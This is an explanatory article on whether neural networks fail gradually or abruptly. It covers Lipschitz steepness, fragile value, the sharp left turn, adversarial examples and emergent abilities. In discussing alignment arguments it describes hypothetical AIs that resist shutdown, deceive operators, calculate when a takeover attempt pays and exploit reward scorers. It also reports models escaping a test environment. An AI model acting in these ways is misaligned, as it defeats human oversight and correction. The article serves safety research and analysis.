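# Whether neural networks fail gradually or abruptly

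## What it means to fail gradually or abruptly

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers learned from examples, rather than on instructions a programmer wrote. Researchers disagree about whether these networks fail gradually or abruptly. Some expect a network to make small mistakes before large ones as conditions get harder. Others expect it to perform well up to some point and then collapse. Still others argue that many reported jumps result from how people measure performance, and that a finer measure would show gradual change. The disagreement matters for AI safety because much testing relies on the hope that a system heading for a serious failure will show minor ones first.

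### Where the expectation of gradual failure came from

The expectation of gradual failure comes largely from the connectionists of the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind as a web of simple, neuron-like units. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) observed that damage within a region of the brain usually reduces performance, and more damage reduces it further, but they saw "no single critical point where performance breaks down". They called this graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines in proportion to the damage or disturbance. They contrasted this with an ordinary computer program, in which a broken instruction has no effect until some process needs it, and then that process fails outright.

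Whether a network fails gradually or abruptly depends on where it stores what it has learned. In the networks Rumelhart described in *The Architecture of Mind*, each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. These strengths are called weights, and the network learns by changing them. A positive weight excites the receiving unit, and a negative one inhibits it. Many weights each contribute a little to the answer that a robin is a bird, and also to many other answers, so losing a few weights makes many answers slightly less accurate.

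In a later chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's book, McClelland quantified this for a simple memory that links pairs of patterns. He used d′, psychologists' measure of sensitivity, to describe how clearly the incoming signal separates the output units that should switch on from those that should stay off. If a random fraction p of the connections survives, d′ falls to √p times its original value. So a network that loses half its connections keeps about 71 per cent of its sensitivity, and one that loses three quarters keeps half.

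As connections are lost, error rates rise faster than sensitivity falls, but they still rise gradually. McClelland wanted a d′ of 5, at which fewer than 1 per cent of the units err in either direction. If the noise follows a bell curve and the switching threshold is midway, the error rate is about 0.6 per cent with every connection intact, roughly 4 per cent with half of them gone and 11 per cent with three quarters gone.

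McClelland himself acknowledged that a small drop in a network's sensitivity can take it from passing to failing a fixed standard of accuracy. This happens when the network already holds as many associations as it can while meeting the standard, so any damage pushes it below. His remedy was to store fewer associations, so that the network could lose some accuracy and still pass.

### From scores to a label

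Modern networks follow the same general plan, with units arranged in layers and, in the larger networks, many billions of weights. In a network that labels photographs, the image enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the list, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The program reports the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between that score and the next highest. A language model works much the same way, except that it scores every word or word fragment that could come next.

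Training sets the network's weights. The training program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a continuous measure of error that is high when the network gives the right answer a low score. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this process many times. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They may later fine-tune the network, which means training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

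Accuracy, unlike loss, counts right and wrong answers and ignores how close each one was. Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cat and scores "cat" at 2.05 and "dog" at 1.95. The difference is +0.1, so the program reports a cat. If the picture gets slightly darker and the scores slide to 1.95 and 2.05, the difference passes through zero to −0.1, and the program reports a dog.

That change lowered the network's probability for "cat" from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, using the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Both changes were small, but accuracy on this photograph jumped from 1 to 0.

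### Steepness

A function is continuous if its output changes as little as anyone likes, provided that the input changes by a small enough amount. The definition sets no limit on how small "small enough" has to be, and that is its weakness as a reassurance. The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing number. A function f has a Lipschitz constant if some L satisfies, for every pair of inputs x and y,

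|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

where the bars stand for distance. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the standard definition: the constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. Put another way, it is the largest factor by which the function can multiply the distance between two inputs. For the function 3x it is 3. The function x² is continuous too, but it has no such constant over the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper. Between −1 and 1 the constant is 2.

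In the cat example, steepness and margin together determine how much the image can darken before the label changes. The score difference must fall by 0.1 before the label flips. If that difference has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the image must move a distance of at least 0.05. If the constant is 2,000, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.00005. The label may well stay the same under a larger change, because the constant is only an upper limit on how steeply the output changes, as *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out.

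Common networks are continuous functions from their numerical inputs to their scores. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains why this is true of plain layered networks. Each layer takes weighted sums and passes them through a function whose slope lies between 0 and 1, and a chain of Lipschitz functions is itself Lipschitz and therefore continuous. However, some of the units that Rumelhart described switch from 0 to 1 when their input crosses a threshold, and the output of a network built from those units can jump. Designers now mostly use units without a hard switch because training by small adjustments relies on slopes.

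A language model turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, and its scores vary continuously with those numbers. But a user can't change a prompt by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest possible edit is a single character.

The argument is usually about how steep a network is and what to measure, and rarely about whether the network is continuous. Steepness is hard to determine. The simplest upper bound, which *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses, is the product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The true figure may be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

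In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and Hess (2025) ran into this problem with transformers, the design behind today's language models. They kept a proven upper limit on steepness throughout training. With the limit below 10, a network of 145 million weights reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. To match the 39.4 per cent of an ordinary baseline, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. Nobody has measured a slope like that, and the network may be far less steep, but a limit that high rules out practically nothing. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) describes conclusions about the smoothness of large language models as scarce.

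### Three questions that get mixed up

Someone who says that networks fail gradually may mean that the function a network computes is smooth, that its failure rate changes smoothly, or that an observer could have predicted the failure. These claims are easy to confuse, and one can be true when another is false.

Suppose a network labels a thousand photographs correctly, and each added unit of fog reduces every margin by 0.1. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network mislabels about a hundred more photographs with each unit, so accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 90, then 80. If every margin instead lies between 0.41 and 0.49, accuracy stays at 100 per cent through four units of fog and drops to zero at the fifth.

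The scores changed as smoothly in the second case as in the first. Accuracy fell abruptly rather than gradually only because the margins were spread differently. Whether an observer could have predicted the collapse depends on what they had recorded. Accuracy was perfect in four measurements and gave no warning, but the average margin fell by 0.1 each time, so someone logging it could have identified in advance the step at which the labels would go wrong.

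A failure rate can also rise gradually and still surprise people, because it is too low for a test to detect. Suppose a chatbot's rate of serious errors rises slowly from one in 100,000 requests to two in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests would find no errors about 99 per cent of the time before the change and 98 per cent of the time after it, so testers would learn almost nothing from it. Across ten million requests from the public, however, the expected number of serious errors would rise from 100 to 200.

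Whether failure looks gradual or abrupt can also depend on whether one measures the average case or the worst case. The average case is a network's behaviour on inputs drawn at random. The worst case is its behaviour on the most damaging input within a stated set, such as all images within a certain distance of a given photograph. If one alteration in a million flips the label, the average failure rate is one in a million, but the worst case is a failure. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make the model err, belong to the worst case. As the set of allowed alterations grows, the average failure rate may hardly change, but the worst case for a given photograph switches from success to failure as soon as the set includes an alteration that flips the label.

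The same split appears in measurements of steepness. A constant that covers every possible input has to cover images of pure static that nobody will send. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* therefore also looks at the neighbourhood of real data, where the steepness at sample points gives a lower bound. This is closer to what ordinary users encounter, but it gives little assurance against someone searching for inputs where the network is steep.

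### What is being varied

A claim that a network fails gradually must also specify what is changing. It can be the input, as with the fog, or the weights, as when engineers delete some of them, round them off or fine-tune them. A network's scores are usually continuous in both, but these are separate properties with separate constants, and a network that tolerates noisy images may tolerate altered weights badly. Newhouse and Hess note that networks are often highly sensitive to changes in both inputs and weights.

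The length of training can also vary. Each step shifts the weights only slightly, but abilities don't have to arrive slowly. In psychology, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) described a continuous perspective on how children learn to predict which side of a balance scale will drop. The children appear to pass through stages, each with its own rule. On the continuous perspective, the transitions between stages are less abrupt than they look, and the rule-like behaviour emerges from small changes in connection weights. This reasonably explains how learning can look like a series of stages without a sudden change underneath. It doesn't limit how much behaviour can shift over a short stretch of training, which depends on how steeply behaviour changes with the weights.

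The mathematics of continuity is even less help when the training data or the size of the model changes. Adding a hundred documents to a training set may be a tiny change, but it affects the finished weights through the entire training run, and a Lipschitz constant for the finished network does not bound that effect. Models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so a curve of performance against size only connects a handful of points, and whether it looks smooth depends partly on how far apart they are.

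People often call sharp bends in such curves "phase transitions", a term from physics for a rapid change in a system's behaviour as some quantity passes a critical value. For example, warming water from 98 to 99 °C at sea level does very little, but at 100 °C it boils, and the steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room. Physicists can state which quantity controls the change, where the critical value lies and why. Phase transitions can also happen without a jump. As iron warms, its permanent magnetism shrinks continuously, more and more steeply near the end, and reaches zero at about 770 °C.

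People who apply the term to a network often mean only that a line on a graph turned sharply. The label doesn't establish that a critical value exists, that the turn would occur in the same place in a second training run, or that anything in the network is truly discontinuous. An abrupt change can also be predictable, as when a thermometer shows that water is about to boil.

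## The case that failures are gradual

McClelland's simple memory failed gradually because it spread each answer over many connections. In AI safety, the case for gradual failure is more about goals than damage, and concerns a system that has learned roughly, but not exactly, what people want. Developers have time to notice and correct a slightly wrong goal if it makes the results slightly worse, but they may not if it ruins everything.

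### A slightly wrong idea of what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a future shaped by anything less than a detailed and reliable copy of human values would be worth almost nothing. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned this in "But exactly how complex and fragile?" (2019). Grace noted that the usual illustrations involve a person who writes a description of a good future and forgets something, such as boredom or consciousness. A powerful machine then follows the description exactly and produces a universe that is endlessly repetitive or has nobody in it to experience anything.

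Grace suspected that these stories exaggerate the difficulty. In them, one writer works for an hour, but a hundred people working for a hundred years might get quite close to describing human flourishing. More importantly, nobody has to write the description by hand, because a machine can learn from examples what flourishing looks like.

Grace compared values to faces. Someone describing a face in words may well forget the nostrils, and then every picture drawn from the description will look wrong. A network trained on photographs learns to include nostrils without anyone mentioning them. It still makes mistakes, but most of its pictures look very much like faces. Grace guessed that learned values would be imperfect in the same way, and therefore much less likely to destroy everything of worth than values written out by hand. Grace used the comparison again in "Counterarguments to the basic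 AI x-risk case" (2022).

The comparison shows that a thing can be complex without being hard to learn, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that pursues its goal as hard as it can. One commenter on Grace's 2019 essay proposed checking whether the image a classifier scores highest looks right to a person. Researchers who search for such images tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns. So a network's score for "face" can work well on ordinary pictures but be a poor guide to the picture that scores highest. A system that imitates good examples stays near the ordinary pictures, while one that searches for the highest score may not.

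### Close by what measure?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Grace's question assumes a way of measuring distance. Two descriptions of a good future may look nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. Human values might well tolerate errors that people consider small, but Wentworth argued that they do not tolerate errors that are small by many simple mathematical measures, and that nobody knows how to write down the right measure.

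Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning such measures. Hand-written rules for vision or speech recognition would also be very fragile, yet networks handle both. Shah attributed adversarial examples to image datasets that are too poor for a network to learn the concepts people use. He predicted that with richer data, a vision model would learn approximately the human concept of a tree.

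Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and doubted that anyone could tell whether a network had learned the right measure. They differed partly because Shah was predicting what will probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something an engineer could check, so someone can accept Shah's forecast and still refuse to rely on it. Wentworth compared the situation to building the world's largest bridge. It is comforting that earlier bridges stayed up, but a safety engineer would still want to simulate the new one.

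Alex Turner, who reviewed the exchange about a year later, thought that both sides had left too much unstated. Turner argued that fragility is how much the outcome worsens when something is disturbed, so it is undefined until one specifies what is disturbed and what happens afterwards. A small error in a system's goal may be disastrous if the system is an all-powerful optimizer, but may do little harm if people can keep adjusting the system. Two people can therefore agree on the size of the error and still disagree about fragility.

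Wentworth preferred to keep the later events out of the definition and ask which disturbances matter under which constraints. In the discussion under Turner's review, Wentworth offered a toy model. It takes the best possible state of the world and approximates value nearby with a second-order expansion. At a peak the slope is zero, so the first thing that matters is how sharply value curves downwards in each direction. With two directions, x and y, and a best value of 100, such an expansion might be

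V(x, y) = 100 − 100x² − y²

Suppose a slightly wrong goal leads a system to settle one unit away from the peak. The value is 99 if it misses along y, but 0 if it misses along x. The curvature along each direction is given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which are −2 for y and −200 for x. A modest error therefore hardly matters if the system can only change y, but it may eliminate all the value if the system can also change x.

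The model partly supports Grace's view. Loss grows with the square of the miss, so a miss of 0.1 along x loses only 1 point out of 100, and halving the miss cuts the loss to a quarter. But the real world has far more than two directions. If a hundred of them curve as steeply as x, a miss of 0.1 in each loses all 100 points. Wentworth said that the model has "a very long list of problems". One is that an expansion around the peak describes only the area near it, and cannot show whether there is a sudden drop further out.

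Turner mentioned a guarantee that doesn't depend on staying near a peak. If a system perfectly optimizes a reward function whose error never exceeds ε, it loses at most 2ε per time step compared with optimizing the correct function. This is because, at worst, the wrong function overrates the plan the system picks by ε per step and underrates the best plan by ε per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the error is never above 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02 per step.

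This proves that failure is gradual, but ε is the largest error in any situation, not the average. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right in 999 situations out of 1,000 and off by 1 in the last. The average error is 0.001, but the guaranteed limit on the loss is 2, which rules out nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learned reward is too high in that one situation, a strong optimizer will tend to steer towards it.

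### Correcting errors along the way

Grace's other argument doesn't depend on learned values being especially accurate. A slightly wrong goal causes permanent disaster only if the AI takes over before anyone can fix it. If AI becomes a large part of the world while people can still modify it, the outcome depends on "the speed of correction vs. the speed of AI influence growing". Grace pointed out that corporations and individuals already pursue aims that differ from everyone else's, and that laws and social pressure imperfectly hold them in check.

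Grace called this an empirical question about the size of different effects. For example, suppose that the harm from a model's faults would otherwise grow by half with each generation, and that developers remove half of it each time. The harm then falls by a quarter per generation. If it would otherwise triple, removing half still leaves it growing by half per generation.

AI developers have turned this reasoning into a policy called iterative deployment, in which they release a system, learn from its faults and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI was already defending the policy in 2023. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes a passage in which the company said it wanted to deploy less powerful versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

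OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The company said that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is discontinuous, developers can only practise for the decisive moment and treat present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI said it took this approach in 2019 when it held back the language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

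Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed that history. According to The Decoder, he saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early case of iterative deployment, not a departure from it.

A commenter replying to the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave a reason to expect models to improve in small steps. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that the computing power needed to train a model grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so halving a model's error takes about a million times as much computing, and ten times as much reduces the error by only about 11 per cent. The commenter reasoned that if each model is only about 10 per cent more capable than the last, safety methods that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can then add whatever they find missing to the training data or the model's written rules of behaviour.

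The commenter named two exceptions, a large improvement in algorithms and AI that improves itself. Byrnes objected that the argument covers only growth driven by computing power. Byrnes feared a "sharp left turn", a leap in ability that safety training doesn't survive. That leap would come from systems that keep learning by themselves, as humans did for 100,000 years with much the same brains.

The word "continuous" can also mislead. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that forecasters use the word for progress that stays on its past trend. Such progress can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected a transformation to start within a few years and the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. Predicting a change that large doesn't give anyone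 more time to correct mistakes. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* separately warns that important changes between one model and the next may stop earlier precautions from working.

OpenAI's statement was more careful on this point than some of its critics acknowledged. OpenAI warned against assuming "alignment by default" and described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

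### How OpenAI's position changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) still credited iterative deployment, describing failures of long-running models and the safeguards the company had improved as a result. But that summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff ran smaller ones and looked for more evidence of alignment.

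The incident exposed a gap in the policy, because OpenAI learns from released systems under iterative deployment, and this harm came from models that were still being tested. OpenAI's response was still gradualist in one respect, since it used smaller training runs to learn about a larger one. That works only if the larger run doesn't produce a new kind of failure.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, openly doubted such predictions. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *RSI真的来了* his view that there is no satisfactory theory of how machine intelligence generalizes, and that the results of large training runs often astonish the people who run them. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026). Later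 that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It cited "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason such documents are hard to make rigorous.

By November OpenAI wanted explicit limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for them in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, took this to mean that there are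 no limits. OpenAI has kept the idea of advancing in steps, but it now asks for evidence before each step, whereas in 2025 it stressed what it could learn afterwards.

OpenAI's own measurements show why a steady trend may not be enough. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure of progress. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The second drop was about twice the first, but the change in capability was arguably far greater. Pachocki also reports that losses fell much faster in 2026, which makes the steps between models larger than the commenter assumed.

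### What the gradual view predicts

If the gradual view is right, a model's failures should become steadily more frequent and more serious as its inputs get stranger, its weights are damaged further or its training gets longer. Suppose three successive models cheat on 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3 per cent of their tasks. Each rate is about 1.6 times the one before, so the fourth model should cheat on about 2 per cent. A rate of 30 per cent would be strong evidence against the view.

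If failures are gradual, milder ones should also precede serious ones. Before a model sabotages a safety test, earlier models or checkpoints should have broken minor rules often enough for a reasonably large test to catch them. Training that stops one model from deceiving its users should work on the next with only modest changes. And if Shah is right about richer data, a network's judgments of similarity should come to match people's, including on inputs that someone has chosen to fool it.

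The strongest evidence that failures are not gradual would be a serious kind of failure that appears in one model after careful testing found no trace of it in the previous model or in a checkpoint saved shortly before.

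## The case that failures are abrupt

There are three independent arguments for expecting abrupt failure. A slightly wrong version of human values may lose what matters about them, an AI's abilities may extend further than its good behaviour, and networks with excellent average scores already make absurd mistakes on inputs that look ordinary.

### Fragile value

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines minds that lack only boredom or only consciousness. It also imagines one that has every feeling people enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. This mind feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky concluded that "A single blow and all value shatters", but added that this is true of several human values, not all of them.

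Yudkowsky's argument treats value more like a product than an average. Suppose a future scores between 0 and 1 on each of ten things that matter. If nine score 1 and the last scores 0, the average is 0.9 but the product is 0. The product still changes continuously, falling from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 as the last score does. The argument therefore assumes that one of the ten is completely absent, not that value drops abruptly. Grace doubted that a system that learns from examples would miss one entirely.

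The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a narrower hypothesis that doesn't depend on anything being left out. If two agents' values would differ slightly even after careful reflection, and one of them optimizes the future extremely hard, the result will probably be worth little to the other. Carlsmith gives exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied by a universe full of them, and someone who cares only about preventing suffering will not object to a universe of rocks.

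The usual argument for abrupt failure is that similar goals lead to similar actions only among familiar options. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness may be hard to tell from a helpful one while it answers ordinary requests. A more powerful search reaches stranger options, where the two ideas of helpfulness may favor very different actions. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how hard a system has to optimize before this happens.

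Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example in which every function is continuous. There are two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources allow only combinations where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best available state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If a planner can't measure beauty and starts from 3 of each, maximizing happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

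If the planner gives up beauty only when it has to, the total first rises to almost 6.6, because there are spare resources. Anyone watching for a warning would have found these early results encouraging. By the time happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and the total is back at 6. Gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness eliminates the remaining beauty. Near the end, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by about 19 times as much.

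Neth shows that in models of this kind, fully maximizing the proxy drives every quantity the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. But that isn't always harmful overall. A planner who starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, also finishes at 4.25 and is slightly better off. The damage depends on how good things were at the start and how far the neglected quantity can fall.

Carlsmith also separates what an AI would do after taking over the world from whether it would try to. The claim that value is fragile mainly supports pessimism about the first. If a takeover were extremely easy, an AI that expected to get 99 per cent of what it wanted under human control might still take over for the last 1 per cent.

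Fragility matters in a different way when a takeover is risky, because the AI may value a future run by people as little as people would value one run by the AI. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values life under human control at 95, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 95 per cent, but if it values that life at 5, any chance above 5 per cent is enough. Carlsmith therefore suggests that people make credible commitments to share power, so that an AI has less to gain from a takeover.

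This arithmetic also shows how an AI's behaviour could change suddenly while its values stay fixed. An AI that follows it will cooperate when the chance of success is 94 per cent and attack when it is 96 per cent, a difference of only two percentage points. The cat photograph's label flipped in a similar way when two scores crossed.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its alignment won't. He called this the sharp left turn.

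The explanation starts from the idea that accurate beliefs and workable plans help whether a system is learning to play a game, write software or plan an experiment. Training on different tasks therefore tends to teach a system the same general methods of thinking, much as different problems about sharing apples teach the same arithmetic. Once a system has enough of these methods, it can apply them in fields it never practised.

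Soares thinks nothing comparable pulls the system towards the goal its developers intended, because the same methods serve almost any goal. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's version of this point. Training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to failed predictions, but does not correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour on every training example.

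In the last step, general planning conflicts with particular safety habits. A system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. Soares expects a capable planner to work this out and override a trained habit of accepting shutdown. In Soares's illustration, a fictional company trains an AI in many simulated worlds. The AI lets designated characters remove it from games, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more general and starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

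Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, so our ancestors ate and had sex. When humans became able to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

Soares also predicted that systems would do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, giving developers a false sense of security. Soares acknowledged that this makes the theory hard to test, since people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. However, Soares said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change the prediction, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn.

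Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that human evolution is no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death, but culture allowed humans to keep some of it. Pope estimated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

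On this account, humans advanced rapidly because they began to keep what individuals learned, almost all of which had previously been lost. AI developers don't train billions of short-lived learners and then delete them, so no similar gain is available to them. Pope also objected to treating modern humans as a system trained in one environment and then moved to another. Each human brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like separate training runs.

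Pope still thought that AI could speed up quickly by doing AI research or gathering its own data, but he expected present safety methods to keep working with ordinary engineering fixes. His reply seriously weakens Soares's historical evidence. It does less to weaken the claim that many different goals fit the same training record, a problem that doesn't depend on human evolution.

Byrnes agreed that evolution is a poor analogy, but thought Pope had explained only how people pass ideas on. Progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics without being given new data.

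Byrnes told a different story, in which a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other drives that work well in Africa at the time. She tests them there and leaves. When she returns in 2025, their brains are much the same, but they have ice cream, video games and birth control. The humans created their own distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they were tested in and the conditions they now live in.

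Byrnes also set out the opposite case, that alignment should generalize further than ability. People usually know what they want before they know how to get it. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do.

Byrnes reconciled the two cases largely by asking how much the AI does on its own. If people review each discovery, they can give feedback on the new options before the AI acts on them. If an AI makes discoveries and builds on them for a long time without review, its motives have to work for options that its developers never considered. AI developers can supervise far more closely than Ev, who was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes was still mostly pessimistic, expecting that people will eventually build systems that work without them.

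In 2025, Byrnes judged that public models could not yet select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. OpenAI's models have since begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but a computer can check a proof. Byrnes was more concerned with subjects such as law and philosophy, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

Soares's version of the argument requires something close to a jump, because in it alignment fails "in the same stroke" as ability leaps forward. Byrnes's version requires only that an AI's options change faster than people can review them. Byrnes expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and feared that developers would waste that time.

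### From misread pictures to misjudged plans

Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) explains why adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network, might matter for alignment. If an AI uses a learned function to judge whether actions are good, the function may be right about nearly every action that comes up naturally but wrong about the unusual ones that a powerful search finds.

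Suppose the function misjudges one plan in a million. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never pick a misjudged one. A system that compares a hundred million plans will come across about a hundred misjudged ones, and it will choose one of them if the function overrates it enough.

Davis traced a disagreement about this back to 2018. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep learning "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power developers used. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. In adversarial training, developers search for altered inputs that fool the network and train it to get them right.

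Davis took experiments with this method as a clue that developers may be able to remove the squiggles. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits. When they attacked it again, the alterations that worked were ones a person could recognise, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with photographs, changing each one by up to 30 units of distance, where two photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130. The alterations that fooled their hardened networks also changed what people reported seeing in a brief glimpse, but random alterations of the same size did not.

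One commenter thought adversarial training only patched symptoms. The method also needs two things that are easier to supply for pictures than for values. Developers must specify which alterations an attacker may make, and it isn't clear what limits to set when the attacker is a superintelligence that can rearrange the world. They also need correct labels. A slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, but a slightly altered plan may be much worse than the original. Asking people to judge every plan would be slow, and Gaziv's results suggest that people can be fooled too.

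Another commenter replied that the gap narrows as models grow. In one test, people relied on shape rather than texture for about 96 per cent of their judgments, and a very large vision model did so for 87 per cent. The commenter added that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" in such models, though they look less strange.

The research organisation FAR AI argued that worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average ability. In 2022, a leading image classifier with proven resistance to small alterations scored 84 per cent on ordinary images, a score less robust classifiers had already reached in 2018. FAR AI's researchers also attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, by training an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used for KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected Go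 programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since playing well means resisting an opponent.

FAR AI worried most about training methods in which one model scores another's work. The scored model learns to do whatever earns a high score, including exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Methods that only imitate human examples are less likely to exploit those mistakes. Such exploitation can happen even if the scoring function is continuous, as long as it is steep enough in a few directions that a small change in a plan produces a large error in the plan's score.

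### What the abrupt view predicts

If value is fragile, results should first improve as a system optimizes an imperfect goal harder, and then get worse while the system's own score keeps rising. Developers could not predict from the early improvement when results would start to get worse. They could look for that point by comparing the score with an independent judgment of the results at several strengths of optimization.

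If the argument from adversarial examples is right, models will continue to do much better on ordinary tests than against deliberate attacks. A new model might make half as many mistakes on everyday requests as its predecessor but be just as easy to fool. The argument would be much weaker if finding a serious failure took far more effort with each generation, until skilled attackers with large budgets found none.

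Soares's prediction is the hardest to check in advance. Suppose three successive models cheat on 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent of their tasks. A gradualist would expect the fourth to cheat on a little over 0.1 per cent. Soares would expect much the same until a model became general enough, and would then expect several unrelated safeguards, including honesty and acceptance of shutdown, to fail together. It would count against his prediction if models repeatedly mastered fields far from their training, worked in them for long periods without supervision, and still told the truth and allowed people to switch them off.

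## The case that jumps come from the measurement

The best-known evidence of sudden change in language models is about the abilities they gain rather than their failures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks at which small models failed and larger ones succeeded. On a test of simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

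Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. They compared the change to a phase transition and stressed that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. If useful abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones might too.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve steadily and that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers.

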